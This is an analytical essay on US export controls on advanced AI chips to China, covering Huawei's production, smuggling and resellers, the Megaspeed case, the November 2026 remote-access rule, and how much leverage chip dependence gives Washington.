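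Demand for chips will probably keep growing. Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years. He said Huawei had designed its 256,000-chip cluster for models of that size. Six such clusters would need about 1.5 million chips, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of this year's 950DT production.

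Huawei's chips should improve soon. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that the company has moved up the release of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Huawei says the 960 will double the 950's computing power, which would give it a TPP of about 16,000, equal to the H200's. Its memory bandwidth should reach 9.6 terabytes a second, according to the business site Inc. Russia, compared with 8 for the B300. McGuire had not expected Huawei to pass the H200 until the end of 2027. But by the time the 960 is widely available, Nvidia's customers will be using Rubin.

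Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processors on top of each other, which fits more transistors into the same area without better printing machines. It has started with phone chips, and Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports a 53.5% increase in transistor density. AI processors are much harder to stack because they are bigger and hotter. If 70% of phone dies are good, about half of all two-layer stacks will have two good dies. At the same defect rate, only 1% to 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies will. Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend until 2030.

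By then, Chinese memory production could be many times larger. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's output this year and between half and three-quarters of Nvidia's expected production in 2026, but Nvidia would still be far ahead in 2030.

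## How do restricted chips still reach Chinese users?

Some Chinese users buy restricted chips from dealers inside China, who may have old stock or chips brought in without a licence. Others rent time on chips in data centres abroad, often in Southeast Asia. Researchers have individually traced purchases and diverted shipments worth about $15 million, while estimates of the total are in the billions. Renting abroad is better documented than smuggling, and until November 2026 most companies thought it was legal.

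### Purchases from Chinese resellers

*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, published in July 2026 by the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, examined Chinese procurement contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. It reported that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips in that time for 11.94 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about 213,000 yuan per chip. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products, and the chips were often a small part of a large order.

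C4ADS's count of 56 is certainly too low because it covers only chips that the documents name. WireScreen found almost as many orders at Tsinghua University alone over a period of similar length.

C4ADS published four examples and names restricted AI chips in only two. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet chosen a supplier. The other two examples are contracts for networking equipment and servers at a Peking University hospital project and for a facial recognition server.

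A purchase inside China doesn't prove that anyone recently broke US law. The US ban applies to sellers and exporters, and buying the chips is legal in China. In 2024 Reuters found that ten Chinese organisations had obtained banned Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte after the rules tightened in November 2023. The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* reports that Reuters could not tell whether the 11 sellers had used older stock. Nvidia said the products had been widely available before the restrictions.

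Chips imported before the export controls can't explain every case. Nvidia began selling the H200 in 2024, when the rules already barred it from China, so the H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought in autumn 2026 must have arrived after the controls took effect. Either someone brought them in without a licence, or they came in the licensed shipments that began that August and ended up with a buyer that US rules still excluded.

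### Shipments through third countries

C4ADS (2026) used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, an average shipment would be one server with eight or nine chips, and all 50 would contain about 440 chips.

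This is some of the most direct public evidence of diversion, because C4ADS tracked goods across borders instead of inferring their route from a sale in China. The evidence is incomplete because C4ADS could count only shipments whose records mention the chips, and it says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

The larger cases are allegations. The $2.5 billion of chips in the Supermicro indictment would be worth nearly 200 times as much as the shipments C4ADS traced.

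The highest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, excluding the chips Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. The figure comes from a model that tracks the production and destination of AI chips. The model is a commercial product, so outsiders can't easily check how the firm decided where each chip went.

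Gigawatts measure electricity, so turning them into chips takes an assumption. Suppose that an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts and the newer B200 about 2, counting each chip's share of its server and cooling:

1.5 gigawatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts = 1 million H100s

1.5 gigawatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 750,000 B200s

Even the H100 version would exceed the computing power Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026, which is 880,000 H100-equivalents. At $30,000 a chip, it would have cost more than $20 billion. If SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling could also explain more of the Nvidia chips in IDC's shipment counts than the known cases do. But known allegations total only a few billion dollars, and no public evidence would narrow that gap much.

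### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's resignation

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company often at the centre of these arguments, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS cites Bloomberg and The New York Times for the claim that it was the largest importer in Southeast Asia. The $4.6 billion covers everything it imported and doesn't show how much, if any, went on to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies and "may also have" smuggled some into China. The evidence for renting is much better than the evidence for smuggling.

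Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). It took its present name in 2023, when its shares passed to a company in the British Virgin Islands. Later that year the shares moved again, to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman. C4ADS concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

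Investigators have not publicly established that Megaspeed diverted chips. US authorities opened an inquiry in 2024, and Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation. Singapore began its own inquiry in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. It found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, had committed a crime, though it suspected she had played down her role. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls and that there is no evidence of illicit transfers.

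On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion but did not say diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

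Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that day that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, and Beijing rejected the allegation. Nvidia's board said his personal behaviour had been inconsistent with its code of conduct, Mint (2026) reported. The board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November after consulting senior US officials, while its independent investigation continued, according to Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026). There has been no public finding that he violated export-control law.

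### Computing centres inside China

On 13 November Reuters published a review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It found projects and equipment agreements worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that involved restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes plans that developers had not carried out, as well as buildings and power systems, so spending on chips would be much lower, according to Financial Express' *Over $3 billion in China AI projects linked to restricted Nvidia processors*.

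The table shows the main projects in Baptista, in *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres*.

| Location | Reported value (billion yuan) | Nvidia chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xianyou, Fujian | 6.2 | H100 | Seeking commercial partners |
| Shaanxi | 3.0 | H100 and H200 | A state-owned group's subsidiary has won a contract |
| Jilin | 2.26 | H100, alongside Chinese chips | Government prospectus from April |
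| Inner Mongolia | 1.5 | 625 H200 servers | Work reportedly begun on two buildings |
| Gansu | 1.16 | About 3,072 H100s and H200s | Construction contract awarded in July; delivery of chips not established |
| Fujian (Damingcheng) | 0.76, for a services contract that ended early | H800 | Built |
| Wuxi, Jiangsu | Not given | H800 | Operating by March 2025 |

The first five projects account for 14.1 billion yuan, more than 60% of the total, and Baptista reports no delivery of chips to any of them. The two existing clusters use H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until November 2023. Some developers may also have hoped to get H100s or H200s legally, since the January 2026 rule let Chinese customers seek licences for both. The review is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, though it is good evidence that local governments and companies still planned around Nvidia chips in 2026. Reuters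 did not connect any of the projects to Megaspeed.

Centres like these can sell computing time to customers elsewhere in China, so a laboratory can use an H800 without appearing in any record of a chip purchase.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also send its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, train a model there and download the result, so no chip enters China. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, writes that Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan and that ByteDance has rented from several in Southeast Asia, especially Malaysia (Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*).

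Selling computing as a service to Chinese users seemed lawful for years. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but did not mention computing sold as a service. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while these arrangements spread.

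Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If capacity inside China doubled during 2027, remote capacity would have to triple to reach that share. Miller gives similar figures, about a fifth now and perhaps a third next year, but he doesn't name their source, so they may not be independent of the Institute's estimate.

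Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If chips rented remotely supply a fifth to a quarter of the total, smuggled chips would supply a similar share. The rented share is easier to believe because renting leaves evidence, such as contracts and large data centers.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. Even if he is right, that doesn't show how the companies got access to the chips, which could have been smuggled, rented or a mix of both.

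### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

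Aggregate TPP is the sum of the processing performance of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would also exceed it. The limit is low for a company that trains large models but high for a university. In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each, separately from the four H200s that the university bought that autumn. If the servers had been abroad, their 16 chips would have used about 2% of the limit.

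The bureau counts the capacity that covered companies receive at one data centre or across "linked" ones that pool their work. It also expects chip sellers to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use. The requirement also covers chips already installed, if the operator later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold.

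A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which US officials consider likely routes for diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, but the data-centre rule still applies to them.

Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nvidia has also reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. These are early signs that the rule is having an effect, though delayed contracts may still go ahead with a licence.

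### What the rule leaves open

The bureau has said it will review applications case by case, but it hasn't said what it will look for. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that nobody knows what happens to a data centre that applies in time but doesn't get a licence within the 90 days. If the bureau approves most applications, Chinese companies could keep much of their rented capacity.

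The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It exempts systems used only to rank or recommend products and content, if the supplier reports them. That exemption could help social media and shopping companies, but the same chips can train a language model, so officials would have to check that the use hasn't changed. The rule also doesn't affect chips already in China.

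The bureau now says that the 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Rental deals that both sides thought were legal could therefore become enforcement cases. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deals "contestable".

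The bureau may also lack the power to enforce all of the new rule. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit authority over cloud access, but the bill passed the House of Representatives and has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law lets the bureau regulate a foreign company's computing service as well as the export of the chips. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule, but the 90-day deadline falls four weeks later.

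## How much leverage does the dependence give export controls?

Export controls give Washington considerable power over China's large AI developers and very little over Chinese military units. A PLA laboratory can work with one or two servers, which it can usually get through a reseller, but a company that trains leading models needs tens of thousands of chips. The controls have kept Chinese developers short of computing power, but there is no public sign that they have won concessions from Beijing, which has since used its own control over supplies the United States needs.

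### What makes a dependence usable

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out much of the theory of this kind of leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany gained power over the smaller countries of southeastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Either government could have stopped the trade, but only Bulgaria would have suffered much.

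Hirschman described two ways in which trade gives a country power. The "supply effect" is the strength it gets from the goods themselves, such as oil for its army. The "influence effect" is its ability to make a trading partner give way by threatening to stop trading. It is greatest when the partner gains a lot from the trade, when adjusting to the loss would be slow and painful, and when powerful groups in the partner's country make their living from the trade.

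The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied similar ideas to modern networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Payments, data and many industrial goods pass through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut somebody off. Farrell and Newman call cutting somebody off a "chokepoint effect". One example was the removal of Iranian banks from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. Advanced chips have hubs too, chiefly Nvidia for design and TSMC for manufacturing, and American export law reaches both.

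A government can use a buyer's dependence effectively as leverage if it controls the few suppliers, the buyer has no close substitute, officials can keep the goods from the buyer, and the buyer needs a long time to adapt.

### Military units and AI developers compared

| Condition | Chinese military units | Leading Chinese AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Weak: hundreds of resellers can fill a small order | Strong: only a few firms can supply chips in bulk |
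| No close substitute | Weak: Huawei's chips can do most of the known tasks | Strong for now: Huawei cannot make enough |
| Enforceable denial | Very weak: an order is often a single server | Partial: smuggling and renting have supplied a large share |
| Time to adapt | About a year | Several years |

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, using figures from Stanford University, reports that American companies accounted for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Nvidia at 67%, Google at 18% and Amazon at 11%. This concentration matters much less to a military institute that wants eight chips than to a developer that wants 100,000, because the institute buys from a reseller that may already have them in stock.

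Feith (2026), the former US official who testified to the Senate in June, cited an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate was 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power. At that level, enforcement would have had to stop almost 99% of the smuggling to leave fewer than the 8,000 chips needed to give a thousand PLA units one eight-chip server each. The military could also have outbid other customers for the chips that got through.

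It takes a much smaller loss of chips to affect AI developers than to affect the PLA. McGuire calculates that the computing power used to train a leading model has grown by a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018. A developer that stopped adding chips would need about 18 times as much computing power within two years to keep up. A PLA unit that analyses radar images can carry on with the same server.

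This comparison supports the scepticism in *Silicon Twist* about controls aimed at particular buyers. The paper predicted that new resellers would replace any that Washington listed, and WireScreen later mapped 374 suppliers. Feith complains that additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. More listings would probably do little to stop small orders, but they can seriously damage a target that depends on a central supplier. Phytium, a chip designer that supplied a Chinese hypersonics laboratory, relied on TSMC to make its chips and lost that manufacturer when the United States listed it in 2021.

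The rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 isn't designed to restrict military orders either. The PLA logistics force's contract with Paratera would cover, over a year, less than a third of the computing power that a foreign data centre can still rent to Chinese companies without a licence. But the rule can affect the military indirectly by slowing the companies whose models the PLA adopts.

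### Denying capability

The argument for denial is that chips make China stronger, so Washington should withhold them whether or not threats would change Beijing's behaviour. It relies on Hirschman's supply effect.

In the most detailed estimate, from December 2025, McGuire calculated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would get more computing power that year than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times the size of Colossus in Memphis, then the largest in operation. He also warned that Chinese cloud companies could start competing with American ones abroad. None of this happened, largely because Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved.

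Feith cites the behaviour of Chinese companies as evidence that the controls work. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that their companies are short of advanced chips. Those statements could partly be excuses for trailing American rivals. The smuggling is better evidence, because buyers would not pay extra and risk a failed delivery for chips they could easily do without.

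The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) supported the same view on 18 November. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study the security risks of trade with China. One chapter of the report covers China's efforts to control each layer of AI technology, from chips to models. According to Stan (2026), in *US report*, the commission found a substantial gap in computing power, "largely due to U.S. export controls". It also found that China still trailed in advanced manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and software.

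The commission found that China was trying to evade the controls to get chips for what the PLA calls "intelligentised warfare", meaning AI in weapons, command, targeting and logistics (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). Procurement records rarely confirm a delivery, so this is evidence of attempts, not necessarily of success.

The commission's explanation of the computing gap is plausible but probably overstates the controls' effect. According to McGuire, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025. He attributes most of that difference to China's shortage of chips, but American companies also have more money to spend. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) notes that China attracts less private investment in AI than the United States and that Beijing allocates some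 of its chips inefficiently.

According to Radio Free Asia, the commission asked Congress to amend the 2018 export-control law so that anyone selling advanced AI chips to China would have to prove that the sale did not use up wafers, high-bandwidth memory or packaging capacity that American customers needed. The January 2026 rule on the H200 already contains a narrower version of that requirement.

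### Do a few months matter?

Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, which counts against the expectation that the controls would keep China far behind. One reply is that Chinese developers have made up for missing chips by copying. A joint report by two committees, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November 2026, found that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. This method, called distillation, means training one model on the answers of a better one. Moonshot, one of the companies accused, has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to distillation.

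Falling costs are a harder problem for the case for denial. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, has been falling about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science test the cost fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. A developer with a sixth of its rival's computing power can therefore wait until the same result costs a sixth as much. The wait is roughly:

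Delay in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

| American advantage in computing power | Delay if costs fall 13-fold a year | Delay if costs fall threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 12 months |
| 6 times | 8 months | 20 months |
| 12 times | 12 months | 27 months |
| 17 times | 13 months | 31 months |

Epoch AI's figure measures the price of running a model, which also falls when chips improve. The computing power needed probably falls more slowly, and training costs may follow a different trend, so the last column shows a slower rate. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers learn each efficiency trick as soon as American developers do.

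With costs falling 13-fold a year, a sixfold advantage is worth about eight months, which is close to the lag people observe. Doubling the advantage to twelvefold adds only three or four months, or seven to eight at the slower rate. Tighter controls can therefore lengthen China's delay, but each extra month costs more in enforcement and lost sales than the one before.

Early reports about the November rule describe delays of about this size. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, though Zhipu was already behind schedule and American companies were also trying to stop distillation. Kyle Chan of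 the Brookings Institution expects the end of distillation to hurt sooner, because it affects updates to existing models. The loss of rented chips should matter more for training the next generation.

The value of delaying China by a few months depends largely on how AI develops. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, says that the argument over export controls increasingly depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think that the United States has a short period in which its lead in computing power could become decisive. Huang and others expect ordinary progress that no single company will dominate. An eight-month delay could be worth almost any commercial cost if Anthropic is right, but if Huang is right, China would reach the same point a little later and the United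 States would have lost the sales.

Computing power also limits how widely a country can use a model it already has. With a twelfth of the chips, Chinese companies could run roughly a twelfth as many copies of the same model, and falling costs help both sides equally. The shortage would hardly affect a commander who wants one AI assistant, but it would limit a military that wanted to analyse video from thousands of drones.

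Even if export controls denied China the best chips, their effect would be limited, as their supporters acknowledge. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the Commission's research staff, argues that open models need less computing power to use, so Chinese factories can keep collecting valuable industrial data without the best chips. Bresnick, who favours strict controls, writes that they would not endanger China's military AI plans "across the board", and calls them a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time. The evidence supports that modest goal better than the goal of stopping the PLA.

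### Bargaining for concessions

The United States could also offer chips in return for something it wants from China. This would work only if Beijing values the chips enough to make that concession and believes that Washington will keep supplying them if it does.

Rented computing power gives Washington more leverage than exported chips. A Chinese company keeps a chip it has bought, but a cloud provider can end a rental almost immediately. Miller notes that some analysts opposed a ban on renting because they thought China might come to depend on access that could be cut off. Rhodium Group examines a version of the idea in which Trump would route China's remote access through the large American cloud companies. Washington would then have both of Farrell and Newman's advantages, because the providers could see who was using the chips and cut them off.

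By the autumn of 2026 Chinese companies were renting an estimated quarter of their computing power abroad. The November rule threatened to cut off most of that supply, and Washington asked for nothing in return. Washington could still bargain over individual licences, because the bureau has promised to consider applications case by case. But if it refuses nearly all of them, Chinese companies will have little left to lose from further threats.

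Beijing's handling of the H200 is the best test of the bargaining idea so far. Washington offered a much better chip than the H20, and Beijing rationed it. McGuire had argued that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, and the H200 offer, made the same month, seemed to prove him right. But if Beijing had only wanted H200s, it would have taken more than a few tens of thousands. Feith suggests that some officials were waiting for Blackwell chips, while others wanted to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's. Both could be true, since several ministries were involved.

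The two governments also set conflicting conditions that even a willing buyer would have found hard to meet. According to *Two Can Play at That Game*, a pseudonymous commentary (Jordamøn 2026), American rules required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad.

Washington's only clear gain was money. A 25% fee on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the autumn quarter would have yielded at most $600 million. No public account of the Trump–Xi meetings mentions a Chinese concession in exchange for chips. Beijing may have made one privately, or agreed to a more generous general trade truce because of the chips, but nobody has shown this.

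Another Rhodium Group report, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, criticises policies that assume governments will "readily trade sovereignty" for American technology. China is the least likely to do so, since it already has a substitute that works for many purposes and has spent years preparing for a cut-off. The United States may have more success with third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tougher licensing, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Malaysia, which needs American chips for its data centres and has no domestic equivalent of Huawei, would find such a threat hard to ignore.

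### China's own chokepoints

China has similar leverage over the United States in rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. Chinese companies refine most of the world's supply, there are few good substitutes, and a new refinery takes years to build. Beijing began requiring export licences for several of these metals in April 2025 and announced much wider controls that October.

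Within weeks, Beijing won the suspension of a US export rule. The Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, automatically applying Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The rule would have made it harder for a company such as Huawei to buy through subsidiaries. Feith says the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and the two governments suspended the rule and the new rare-earth controls together.

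Bresnick thinks Beijing's controls "spooked" Washington into a wider truce over technology. The timing fits, but the administration also had commercial reasons to relax chip export controls, and Nvidia had been asking it to do so for months. The Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) also says that Beijing has used critical minerals to seek concessions in trade talks. It warns that the United States depends on China for other goods too, including the active ingredients of medicines.

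Rare earths also seem easier to bargain with than chips. Carmakers cannot run their assembly lines without rare-earth magnets, so a shortage becomes a political problem within weeks. A shortage of AI chips delays a model by some months, which few Chinese citizens will notice. Beijing can also resume rare-earth exports without giving the United States any lasting advantage, whereas many American officials are reluctant to offer chips in a trade because they think each shipment makes China stronger.

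The Pentagon likewise needs far fewer rare-earth magnets than the car industry and could stockpile them, so Chinese export controls put pressure on the American military mostly through the wider US economy. American chip controls affect the PLA in a similar way, through China's economy.

Chinese AI models may become another source of American dependence on China. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, partly because no American alternative matches their price and performance. The committee considers this a deliberate strategy by Beijing. Reuters has reported that the Trump administration may require American companies to disclose their use of these models. But open-weight models give Beijing less leverage than metals do, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it, and China could withhold only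 later versions.

### Keeping Chinese buyers on American technology

Huang and the officials who supported H200 sales want Chinese developers to keep building for Nvidia's chips. Their reasoning is closest to Hirschman's point about groups that live off a trade. If a generation of Chinese programmers knows only CUDA, their employers have a reason to resist a switch to Huawei, and the programmers' improvements to the software help Nvidia everywhere. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues generally that the country with the largest ecosystem will win, though its case is for AI exports to the whole world.

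Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips also give Huawei less of the money and fewer of the bug reports it needs to catch up. This is the best reason to think that selling an inferior chip could be better than selling nothing. Before 2022, sales to China did seem to hold Huawei back in this way.

Feith answers that market share in chips is the wrong measure. Chinese companies would use the chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then compete with American companies in other countries. The United States might keep its lead in hardware but lose ground in the businesses that run on it. He also rejects the claim that controls cause self-sufficiency, since China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because China succeeded in those industries by building up companies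 that eventually outcompeted foreign suppliers. Huawei has had to do this without access to the best factories, and that restriction slows it more than any other part of the controls.

Bresnick doubts that sales can keep China dependent, and the events of 2026 mostly support him. Chinese customers still wanted Nvidia's chips, but Beijing overruled them. Chinese technology companies seem to have much less success pressing their government to allow the purchases than Bulgarian farmers had in 1938 pressing theirs to keep trading with Germany.

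American officials also made the policy harder to carry out by explaining it in public. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that regulators discouraged H20 purchases partly because of them.

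The vested interests Hirschman described can also form in the supplier's country and weaken its threats. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the bureau. Nvidia now has less at stake, because China brings in a much smaller share of its revenue than it did in 2022. Still, President Trump listens to the case for selling. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that he told CNBC he "felt very strongly" Huang should return to Nvidia.

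Congress and the industry are moving the other way. Nanos, Patel and Sherman write in *No Red Flags* (2026) that suppliers and investors are pulling back from anything connected with China, and they expect more legislation. If that continues, American companies will lose Chinese customers whatever the White House prefers.

### Does using the leverage wear it out?

Each export restriction gives China a reason to develop alternatives. The 2015 ban on Intel processors for a Chinese supercomputer centre probably sped up the centre's move to Chinese designs, and the later controls on AI chips helped Huawei take customers from Nvidia. Jordamøn argues that Washington's policy reversals did the most damage, because they showed Chinese planners that it could withdraw access, restore it and withdraw it again at any time.

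Nvidia's market share is a poor guide to how much leverage the United States has left, though, because Chinese developers are still short of chips. According to RAND, this forces a company to choose between spending money and engineers on moving to Huawei's chips and spending them on its next model. Adapting is therefore a burden that the controls impose, but a company does most of the work only once, and afterwards further American threats matter less to it.

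How fast that happens depends mostly on whether China can scale up its own production. Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies under two policies. In one, Washington lets American cloud companies sell China remote access, and in the other it enforces controls on renting, smuggling and the H200 chip.

| American advantage in 2030 | Chinese chip production disappoints | Chinese chip production expands well |
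|---|---|---|
| Washington sells access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Washington enforces denial | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total were the same under both policies, strict enforcement would cut the computing power Chinese companies could have in 2030 by about 70%, or by about 40% if domestic production expanded well. The firm expects denial to give the US a twelvefold advantage in 2027, but in the optimistic case for China that advantage shrinks to fivefold within three years.

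Chipmaking machines are a longer-lasting source of leverage than chips. The Netherlands, coordinating with Washington, has kept ASML's most advanced equipment out of China since 2019, and Feith calls this the clearest success of the controls. Seven years later, Chinese factories still have no replacement. Feith thinks equipment may matter more than finished chips, because an exported chip gives China computing power now while an exported machine helps it make chips for years. But Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China a great deal of other equipment, and Washington needs their governments' help to stop those sales. Beijing has also told Chinese factories to buy half their tools at home, so the leverage from equipment is eroding too, though more slowly than the leverage from chips.

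The three aims also use up the leverage in different ways. Denial works for as long as the shortage lasts, even if China is trying hard to end it. Bargaining and market dominance require China to stay dependent, so every interruption in supply weakens them. A government that switches between the aims undermines all three, because the interruptions encourage Chinese companies to find other suppliers while the sales relieve their shortage.

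Rhodium Group considers a muddled policy of this kind the most likely outcome, because Washington fears retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. Beijing would then keep funding Huawei's expansion while Chinese developers got some American chips, as they did between the summer of 2025 and November 2026.
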